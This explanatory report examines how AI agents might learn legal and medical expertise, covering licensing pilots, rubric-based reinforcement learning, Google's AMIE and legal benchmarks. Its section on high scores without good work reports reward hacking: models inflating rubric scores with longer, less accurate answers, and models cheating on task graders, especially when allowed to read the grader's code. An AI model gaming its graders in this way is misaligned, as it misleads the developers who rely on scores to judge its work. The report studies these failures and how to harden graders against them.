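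OpenAI's Astra for Law, launched in September 2026, combines an open substitute with this kind of connection. It consists of the general model GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that its search index covers American case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses, with CourtListener supplying the case law. All of this material is public. The model answered more research questions correctly with the index than with web search alone.

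Each firm supplies its own confidential material. OpenAI's engineers have helped the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell build a tool that reviews new agreements and proposes changes, drawing on the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected past deals. Eligible firms can have OpenAI keep none of the data they send through its programming interface. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, is working with OpenAI on ethical walls, the barriers that stop lawyers on one matter seeing files from another. These are easier to maintain when the model reads files but isn't trained on them, because the software can check permission for each document before the model sees it. A fact learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can attach a permission to it.

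Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to Ross, but it has begun connecting its products to AI assistants, including ChatGPT and, according to LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026), Claude. A connector lets the owner charge for access, monitor how customers use the data and cut off access. Once a developer had trained on the content, it would not have the same reason to keep paying.

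For users, connecting an agent to a firm's files may be nearly as good as training it on them, especially for facts such as a client's usual terms. Access to files is a poorer substitute for skill. A partner who has negotiated 300 mergers has a sense of when sellers give way that she could not have gained by reading five passages from old files. An agent with a very large context could study many more files at once, but only from one firm, and it would have to start again on each new task unless somebody stored what it had worked out.

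### Where guarded expertise leaks

The rules protect records better than they protect what someone can learn from them. Suppose a hospital's files show that patients with a certain combination of test results do badly on a common drug. The files are personal data, but the pattern is a general fact about medicine, so a specialist who noticed it may teach it, put it in a textbook or write it into a rubric for an AI company. She cannot supply a pattern that nobody has noticed, which a model might find only by training on the records.

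A trained model can also leak the expertise it learned. If a hospital group licenses its records to a developer, the developer's model may give better answers to every customer, and a rival developer can collect those answers and train on them without ever handling a patient's record. The first developer's terms of service may forbid this, but enforcing them depends on spotting the rival among millions of ordinary users. Trade secrets are especially exposed because they lose legal protection once they become generally known. Even if a firm refuses to share its method, a model may already have learned much of it from former employees or from a less careful competitor that worked the same way.

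## Do professional licences limit what AI can learn, or only what it may do?

Professional licensing restricts what someone may do for a patient or client, but it does not stop anyone learning. A law student may read every published judgment before she may advise anybody, and licensing rules do not prevent a developer from training a model on the same judgments. Confidentiality and copyright do restrict what goes into training data. Licensing could still slow learning indirectly, because a system that may not treat patients never finds out how its own treatments would have worked. Doctors and lawyers who correct its drafts can make up for much of this, but not all.

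### How professional licensing works

In the United States, each state decides who may practise medicine. A doctor must have a degree, pass examinations and train under supervision, and practising without a licence is illegal. State and federal laws also let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). This includes routine renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office that a doctor who renews a prescription has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure that the drug still works.

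An AI that prescribes is hard to place in this system because it resembles both a professional, whom states oversee, and a medical device, which the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Sara Gerke, a law professor, pointed out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state can waive its own rules for such an AI but not federal ones.

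American states also prohibit the unauthorised practice of law. Definitions vary, but generally anyone may publish general information about the law, while only a lawyer may advise a particular person about her own case or represent her in court. A website can explain what a "material adverse effect" clause does, but telling a buyer to insist on keeping the one in her draft contract is legal advice. England and Wales restrict a shorter list of activities, including conducting litigation, and let anyone give most ordinary legal advice.

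### Why feedback from use might matter

A model that assesses skin conditions from photographs can learn from textbooks and labelled pictures regardless of licensing, but licensing prevents it from prescribing treatment on its own authority. As a result, it never learns whether the cream it would have chosen would have cleared up the patient's skin, and the lack of feedback could keep it from improving.

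A coding agent gets much more feedback to learn from. Its program runs or crashes within seconds, and its users accept, reject or rewrite what it produced. If it handles 100,000 sessions a day and users correct one in ten, its developer could collect 10,000 corrections daily. By contrast, Doctronic's AI system, the first that Utah allowed to renew prescriptions, began with a stage meant to cover 250 patients. It was still in that stage seven months into the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

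But licensing is only part of the reason for the difference. Suppose a blood-pressure drug cuts a patient's risk of a stroke from 2% a year to 1.5%. Among 1,000 patients, that means about 15 strokes in a year instead of 20, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. An AI with full permission to prescribe would learn very little from its own results here. Human doctors also learn very little from theirs, and rely on large trials instead. Feedback from use is more informative when results are quick and clear, as when a rash fades or a court orders someone to pay.

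### Feedback that needs no special permission

Licensed professionals may use AI in their own work, and they correct it as programmers do. Nolla Health, a Norwegian company whose app assesses skin conditions, sold treatment plans in the United States before Utah allowed its AI to prescribe. It did not need a waiver because clinicians reviewed the plans, and it has since reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. It had treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months, according to Athletech News. Such reviews resemble the expert corrections that DAgger collects, but developers cannot always train on them because confidentiality keeps many professionals' corrections inside their firms.

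Members of the public provide feedback too. Doctronic had handled more than 14 million health chats before the Utah programme began, according to its proposal to the state. The service is anonymous by default, so most of these chats probably ended without the company learning what happened to the person. But users can go on to a video visit with a doctor, whose conclusions can be compared with the AI's. In a study of 500 telehealth visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Company scientists wrote the study, and nobody independent reviewed it. In law, people may represent themselves, so a tenant can send a letter that a chatbot drafted and come back with the landlord's reply.

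Developers can also simulate patients and clients. A simulated patient is useful for practising with dangers that doctors already know about, such as a stomach ulcer in someone who takes blood thinners, but it cannot reveal a danger that its author never thought of.

The missing evidence is mostly about how people deal with an AI when no professional is involved. Patients may describe their symptoms less fully to a chatbot, or ignore a warning they would have taken seriously from a doctor. A physician who reads the transcript afterwards sees only what the patient typed. The gap is largest in psychotherapy, where the conversation is the treatment, and smallest in tasks such as contract review, where a lawyer can judge the finished draft.

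### Utah's pilots

Utah can allow unsupervised use gradually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator can together set aside a state rule for one product, for up to 12 months at a time. In the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title, the state promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renewed prescriptions for listed drugs. The list had about 190 entries, for conditions such as asthma, depression and high blood pressure, and excluded controlled substances.

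Utah does not regard this as giving an AI a professional licence. A licensed physician's name still goes on every prescription, and patients keep their right to sue, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

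Three of the pilots have similar stages:

| Company | What the AI may do | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common medications | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medications | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly samples |
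| Nolla Health | Issue new prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Daily, in a stage of 500 patients | Weekly samples |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first stage, so that each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move on. Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further than the other two because the AI starts treatments rather than only continuing them. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, for adults whose acne is not severe. The table follows ASCO AI in Oncology's account of Nolla's stages. In the state's stricter account, two physicians must approve each early prescription, and agreement must reach at least 95% before the reviews become lighter.

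The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The board and the AI office have since formed a working group, and the state has removed two drugs from the pilot's list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

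### How review becomes evaluation data

Each review produces a labelled case, which records what the AI recommended and whether a physician agreed. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. It passed the other 28% to a human, and physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overcautious in the rest. Overall agreement was therefore

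0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 85%

The AI and the first physician disagreed on the remaining 15%. In about 6% of all requests, the AI approved a renewal when the physician wanted more information, which could harm someone if the approval was wrong. In about 9%, it was more cautious than the physician thought necessary, which takes up some of a doctor's time. Doctronic analysed the disagreements from the early months using a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

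Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the cases the first one passed.

Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits what an AI's rate of agreement with them can show. According to the slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Legion must reach agreement much more often, on more than 98% of its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). A second physician might fail that test, unless the psychiatric renewals Legion handles are easier to agree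 on.

Small samples also provide little evidence about rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient, the first 250 cases have a 78% chance of including no such renewal, and the first 1,250 have a 29% chance. The later stages cover more patients, but once physicians review only one case in ten, they will miss most individual mistakes unless a patient or pharmacist reports them. The American College of Physicians has objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. This is correct, because the physician and the AI both rely on the information the AI gathered, and neither can take account of a symptom it failed to ask about.

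The same cases can help train the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians called its referrals overcautious. Doctronic's proposal to the state also mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into training, although the agreement forbids selling users' data or using them for other commercial purposes. Each such change makes the earlier agreement rate less informative, because it was measured on the previous version, and the company would need new cases to test the updated system.

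Early in these pilots, the company gets many corrections from professionals, which it could also have obtained without a waiver. Evidence from cases where the AI acted first, which requires a waiver, comes only later. Utah had little of this evidence when it reported on Doctronic after about three months, and most measures of benefit were scheduled for later stages.

### AI law firms in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield, a firm whose only service is an AI assistant that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA did not need to waive its rules. Garfield holds its permission as a firm, and Scottish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator* notes that named solicitors remain accountable for its work. The SRA's *Register of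 licensed bodies (ABS)* lists one of its founders, the litigator Philip Young, as head of legal practice and shows that the firm may conduct litigation.

Debt claims suit learning from use unusually well because the sums are small, the cases resemble each other, and the developer soon finds out whether the debtor paid or the court found for the client. Merger lawyers get no such feedback on most of the clauses they write. In February 2026 the SRA also authorised LawFairy, which handles immigration and citizenship questions. *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* (Thomas, 2026) reported that no other country had copied the SRA's approach by April 2026.

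### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, holding therapy conversations with clients, or producing treatment plans that no clinician has reviewed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting work, with the patient's consent. Violators can be fined up to $10,000.

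The Illinois law is the clearest case of a rule that blocks feedback, because a therapist who corrects a draft plan cannot show how a client would respond to the AI in conversation. But fewer than one in 25 Americans live in Illinois, and developers can learn from users elsewhere. Utah, for example, signed an agreement in 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers. The agreement gives the company 30 days to correct the problem if the app strays into conversations that would require a professional licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The Illinois law would limit what AI can learn about therapy only if many other large jurisdictions adopted similar bans.

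### Protecting patients or protecting professionals

The argument for licensing is that expert work is hard to judge before it does harm. A patient cannot tell a safe prescription renewal from a dangerous one, so the state checks the prescriber in advance and can discipline her later. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. Doctronic's list of drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, though he does not oppose AI prescribing.

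Licensing also protects licence holders from cheaper competitors. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports wider use of AI in medicine, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' economic fears. Supporters of the Illinois law said openly that it was meant to protect providers' jobs as well as patients, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). Keeping out competitors hurts people who cannot find or afford a professional. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, and Garfield's cheapest letter to a debtor costs £2. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, cited access to legal services as a reason for approving Garfield.

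Both motives can be behind the same rule, so the motive is a poor guide to whether the rule is justified. A better test is whether the rule can change in response to evidence. Utah's pilots can show whether a task is safe enough to delegate, provided that the reviewers are careful and independent of the company. A complete ban prevents some harm at once, but it also prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that might justify lifting it. A ban may still be reasonable where a mistake could be fatal or irreversible.

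Some states are considering a permanent arrangement. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. One of the models that Utah's AI office has presented to the medical board resembles a doctor's career, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement. Human residents learn much of their job during residency, and an AI system probably would too, so under this model the licensing process would provide some of the feedback that licensing now prevents AI systems from getting.

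## How far can agents learn without expert demonstrations?

An agent can learn a skill without demonstrations if something can score its attempts. AI systems have surpassed the best people this way in board games and mathematics, where scoring is quick and exact. Legal and medical work is much harder to score, so developers use substitutes such as checklists written by experts and conversations with simulated patients. These still take some expert time, though far less than demonstrations. A model that learns from scores may also learn to raise its score without doing the work.

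### Learning from scores

Suppose an expert plants one error in a draft merger agreement, so that the price in a schedule no longer matches the price in the main text. The agent has to find it. A simple grader gives 1 to an attempt that names the error and 0 to any other. One round of RL then goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task several times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
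2. The grader scores each attempt.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used version of RL, the size of the push for each attempt is

(score − average score) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how far the group's scores are spread out. With four attempts, the results could be:

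| Outcome | Scores | Average | Push for each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One succeeds | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two succeed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |
| All succeed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | None |
| All fail, with partial credit | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.82, +1.63, −0.82, 0 |

When all four attempts fail or all four succeed, none scores higher than the others, so the model has nothing to learn from. Partial credit avoids this because the grader can reward an attempt that at least compared the schedule with the main text.

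Training applies the same reward to every word of an attempt. If the agent wastes ten steps and then finds the error by chance, training reinforces the wasted steps too. The useful steps stand out from the useless ones only over many tasks.

When a task is hard, every attempt in a group often fails. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that a model with a 10% chance of success fails every attempt in 43% of its groups of eight, and learns nothing from those groups. With a 2% chance of success, 27% of groups of 64 would contain no success, and 8% of groups of 128. This explains why people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One of them suggested mixing in a few tasks that the model can't yet do, since training on easier ones may bring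 them within reach.

A gap in a model's training data can therefore prevent RL from making any progress. If the model never does what an expert would do, a pass-or-fail grader gives it nothing to learn from, and the developer has to supply easier tasks, partial credit or a few demonstrations.

### From board games to the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating the recorded moves of strong human players. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules of each game and learned from its wins, draws and losses against itself. Within 24 hours it could beat the strongest existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so it rarely faced one it had no chance of beating.

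In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It took a pretrained model and trained it with RL on problems whose answers a program could check, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Unlike AlphaZero, the model had been pretrained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, so DeepSeek skipped only the demonstration stage. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages, so DeepSeek added demonstrations when training the version meant for users.

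By late 2026, AI was solving problems whose solutions no mathematician could have demonstrated. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found by working with Claude. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It has 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code people have written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

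It took one day to confirm that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
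- Several separately written programs checked the proof's logic.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Understanding the proof is taking longer. His 265-page guide, a draft written with AI help, still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

Human judgment went mainly into the few lines that state the hypothesis, and the computer could check everything else. In mathematics, then, an agent can do the work without first seeing an expert do it. But the case is limited evidence about tacit or guarded expertise. Mathematicians publish their results in full, so pretraining covers the subject unusually well, and Claude had an expert working alongside it.

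### Why legal and medical work is hard to check

A proof checker returns a result as soon as it finishes running, but a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a clause protected her client, and may never find out.

When a result arrives, it depends on much besides the quality of the work. Suppose a better way of writing briefs raises the chance of winning a lawsuit from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need the results of about 1,560 cases argued in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that learned from the outcome of a single case would mostly learn how strong the client's position was.

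Some outcomes are also open to dispute. If a legal case settles, the two sides may never agree on who did better. Two good cancer specialists may recommend different treatments because one gives more weight to living longer and the other to avoiding severe side effects, and what happens to the patient won't show which of them was right.

Some parts of a profession's work are easier to verify than others, though. A program can check whether a cited judgment exists, whether a lawyer calculated a filing deadline correctly or whether a dose is within the safe range. Developers can train agents on these tasks in much the same way as on mathematics. Software is easy to test, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that among the many programs that may pass the same tests, some make better design choices. Developers need another kind of grader for work that depends on such judgment.

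### Rubrics as rewards

The most common substitute for an automatic check is a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train on one. Each question gets its own list of weighted criteria, a second AI model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

One of their examples concerns a man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The criteria and weights are:

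| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results correctly | 3 |
| Explains what the test result means | 2 |

An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly but then recommends the full 780 units scores at least 8 out of 22 on these criteria. A one-line answer that gives only the safe dose scores 5, though an expert would rank it higher. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judging model read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which may avoid some of these mistakes.

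One study compared ways of using expert knowledge by training a small model on about 3,500 medical conversations and testing it on 1,000 others. The test, HealthBench, scores answers against criteria that doctors wrote.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, with a judge giving marks out of 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, with a judge comparing answers with a reference answer | 31.7% |
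| RL on rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL on rubrics that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| RL on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge helped more when used to grade the model's answers than when used to write demonstrations. Given a good answer, the model could also write rubrics about as well as doctors, so a doctor may need to write only the answer. These results are for one small model, and the test resembles the rubric training more than imitation, which probably widened the gap between the two methods.

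Rubrics save expert time because developers reuse them. In its estimate of training costs, Mechanize assumed 64 attempts at a task in each of five training runs, so one rubric would score 320 attempts. A doctor who spent ten minutes grading each attempt by hand would need about 53 hours. A demonstration, by contrast, provides a single example of how to do the task.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard got even more training out of a little expert time. Their model rewrites users' questions so that a search engine finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why some worked better than others. The team turned those explanations into four general criteria, which another model applied during training, and combined its scores with an automatic measure of the search results. Training used 79,000 questions with eight attempts each, or about 632,000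 attempts to score. With a pass-or-fail grader, only 6.5% of the groups of eight attempts contained any difference in scores, compared with 44% for the combined score. After training with the combined score, the model put the right documents among the top three results up to 6% more often. The experiment shows that a few expert gradings can guide training on many attempts, but it does not show that the criteria captured financial expertise, because the questions came from a public general-knowledge set.

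Rubrics can also capture some tacit knowledge. The merger lawyer cannot state a general rule for choosing which clause to fight over, but she can say that the customer contract was the right choice in this invented deal, and a rubric for one case needs only that. She would find it harder to list every way an answer could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written criteria for common mistakes made little difference to training, and suggested that foreseeing such mistakes often takes human intuition and experience in the field. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, propose recovering missing criteria from overall preferences between answers, which would let an expert pick the better draft without explaining her choice.

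### Google's simulated consultations

Google trained AMIE, a medical chatbot, partly on conversations between copies of itself. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe the training loop:

1. For each disease, AMIE wrote imaginary patients, using web pages about who gets it, the symptoms and the treatment.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient and another the doctor, while a third decided when the conversation was over.
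3. A fourth copy, which knew the true diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance. The doctor then tried again with the same patient, and the cycle ran twice.
4. The team discarded conversations in which the doctor missed the diagnosis, trained AMIE on the others and started again with the improved version.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations covering 5,230 conditions. AMIE was imitating its own best attempts, which is not RL in the strict sense, but a score still decided which attempts it learned from. The team could score them because it had chosen each patient's disease in advance. Other qualities, such as empathy, depended on instructions to the critic, so tacit knowledge that demonstrations would have shown now had to be put into words. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability to "articulate what made good dialogue" limited the improvement.

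The next test compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played 159 patients, and each patient had two typed consultations in random order, one with AMIE and one with a doctor. The actors didn't know which was which. Three specialists reviewed each consultation. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it was rated higher on 30 of 32 measures by the specialists and on 25 of 26 by the actors. AMIE diagnosed about as well from transcripts of the doctors' consultations as from its own, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers rather than from asking better questions.

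The doctors were at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by live text chat, and AMIE's longer replies may have seemed more caring. Nearly all the imaginary patients had a disease, whereas much of primary care is ruling diseases out. The trial could not show how much the simulations had helped, because AMIE had also trained on 89,027 transcripts of real consultations and the trial tested only the finished system.

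AMIE therefore still depended on experts. More than 1,000 clinicians had produced the transcripts during their ordinary work over ten years, while clinicians wrote or worked through only 320 examples specially for AMIE. These were exam answers, long replies and summaries of notes. Testing took a good deal of specialist time, because three reviewers assessed each of two consultations for 159 patients, a total of 954 reviews.

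### Synthetic data and skills from elsewhere

AMIE's simulated conversations are synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model produced. They filled a gap, since the recorded consultations covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. AMIE combined recorded expertise from two sources, learning how doctors talk from the transcripts and the features of thousands of diseases from the web. Synthetic data is good at recombining what a model already has, but much weaker at supplying cues the model has never met, such as the pause that helped the merger lawyer find the problem. Forethought notes that training on purely synthetic data often works less well than mixing in some human data.

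Alternatively, the model may already have the skill from other training. A later version of AMIE is good evidence for this. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, built it on Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro without any further medical training, adjusting only its instructions using clinicians' feedback and simulated patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 real patients chatted with it before an urgent appointment. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and reviewers who did not know whose plans they were reading rated its plans about as good overall as the doctors'.

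The comparison was not fully independent, because the doctors could read AMIE's transcript before seeing the patient, and their notes later supplied the final diagnosis. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective, which may be partly because they had local knowledge, such as which tests the clinic can arrange quickly, while AMIE worked only from the chat. Checking also took time, since a physician watched every conversation live and the team waited eight weeks for the final diagnoses.

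Google has continued to test AMIE with actors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a version that consults clinical guidelines while it works, so Google does not have to train it on them. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot of video consultations in which AMIE scored 70% for perception and examination, against 55% for doctors. An automated grader produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the specialists' ratings in the earlier trial.

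Skills seem to transfer better between similar kinds of work. A seller of training tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to make but transfer less well than others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how training on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions improved models' results on agent tests they had not trained on. Almost every office job involves following complicated instructions, but few involve proving theorems. A developer who relies on transfer still needs an expert to check whether the model has the skill, though not to teach it.

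### High scores without good work

The main danger in replacing demonstrations with scores is reward hacking. Imitation carries less of this risk because it trains the model to copy what someone did, not to maximize a score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model that had not gone through the same RL, and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero on the same tasks.

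Training with rubrics can go wrong because the judge gives an answer credit it does not deserve, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models whether the judge was right about the criteria it had just begun to mark as met.

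| Subject and judge | New credits that all three models rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The errors were simple ones. For example, if a criterion required a warning and the reason for it, the judge might accept the warning alone. With the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench rose and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the scores the judge itself gave kept rising. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used both to train and to test their models, so some of the gains in their table may also reflect the judge's errors rather than better answers.

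Even with the strong judge, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that compared the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for adding something false. Xia and colleagues also found that some aspects of quality fell as the total score rose. The judges in these studies were AI models, so doctors might have ranked some answers differently.

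Developers reply that they can make their graders harder to cheat. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked leading models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks and found that 409 (22%) could be cheated. They then used weaker models to find and close the loopholes automatically. Of the repaired tasks, 295 had been open to cheating by Claude Opus 5, and 201 of these withstood three more attempts after the repairs. In one collection, honest solutions still passed about as often as before, but Opus 5 could cheat on 72% of the tasks, down from 100%, when it was allowed to read the grader's code.

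For rubrics, *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing flawed criteria before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model never practises against the same checklist. These methods take almost no expert time, and hardening probably works best for tasks such as software, where a program can confirm that the honest solution still passes. But it cannot supply a criterion that nobody has thought of. For a legal opinion, a legal expert has to read the highest-scoring answers, notice what is wrong with them and add what the rubric missed. She has to do this repeatedly, because new faults can appear as the model changes. Reading 20 answers after each of ten rounds would come to 200, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands that the rubric might score.

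## What do results in law and medicine show?

Suppose that scarce expertise is the main thing holding AI agents back in law and medicine. Their test results should then follow a pattern:

- Models do well on questions whose answers are in print.
- They do badly on work that depends on unwritten practice.
- They improve when developers add restricted material or training from experts.

Results in law fit this pattern fairly well, and results in medicine less well. But an agent can also score poorly on practical work because it wasn't given the facts of the case, made a mistake somewhere in a long task, or was graded harshly. Only some of the evidence can separate these causes from missing expertise.

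### Legal knowledge

LegalBench is a set of 162 short legal tasks, such as classifying how distinctive a trademark is. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a public leaderboard for it, also titled *LegalBench*. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, and 38 models scored above 84%. GPT-5, from more than a year earlier (August 2025), scored 86.02%, only about 2.5 points below the leader.

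Some of the remaining errors may be due to answer format. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, notes that the standard grader requires an exact text match, so a model that replies "the mark is fanciful" gets no credit if the expected answer is "fanciful". Either way, LegalBench scores no longer distinguish the leading models, and scarce expertise is not limiting them on this kind of published knowledge.

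### Legal research

Research questions from real practice are much harder for models. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*. In one question, a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers that broke down, and their manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm, and the correct answer is that it cannot. The agent can search case law and the web for up to three hours. Grading is all-pass, meaning that an answer counts as correct only if it contains every item in the rubric, about nine on average.

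On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and three other models were half a point behind. The average across all the models tested was 28.4%, but it varied a lot with the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Average share fully correct |
|---|---|
| Health law | 48.8% |
| Working out how regulations fit together | 37.8% |
| Whether a rule is still good law | 27.3% |
| Reconciling several authorities | 20.7% |
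| Family law | 15.9% |

Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling authorities, such as courts that disagree, than on the rest. A year earlier, Vals AI (2025) had given lawyers and AI products the same research questions. The AI products were more accurate overall, but lawyers did better in about a third of the categories, including those that involved distinguishing similar precedents, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Lawyers learn much of this skill by watching which arguments courts accept, so the result fits the idea that models lack knowledge of unwritten practice.

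The family-law result could also fit this explanation. American family law varies by state and gives judges wide discretion, and many trial rulings are never published, while much of health law consists of public regulations. But the benchmark has only 22 family-law questions, and they may be harder for reasons unrelated to what models have learned.

### Adding legal sources

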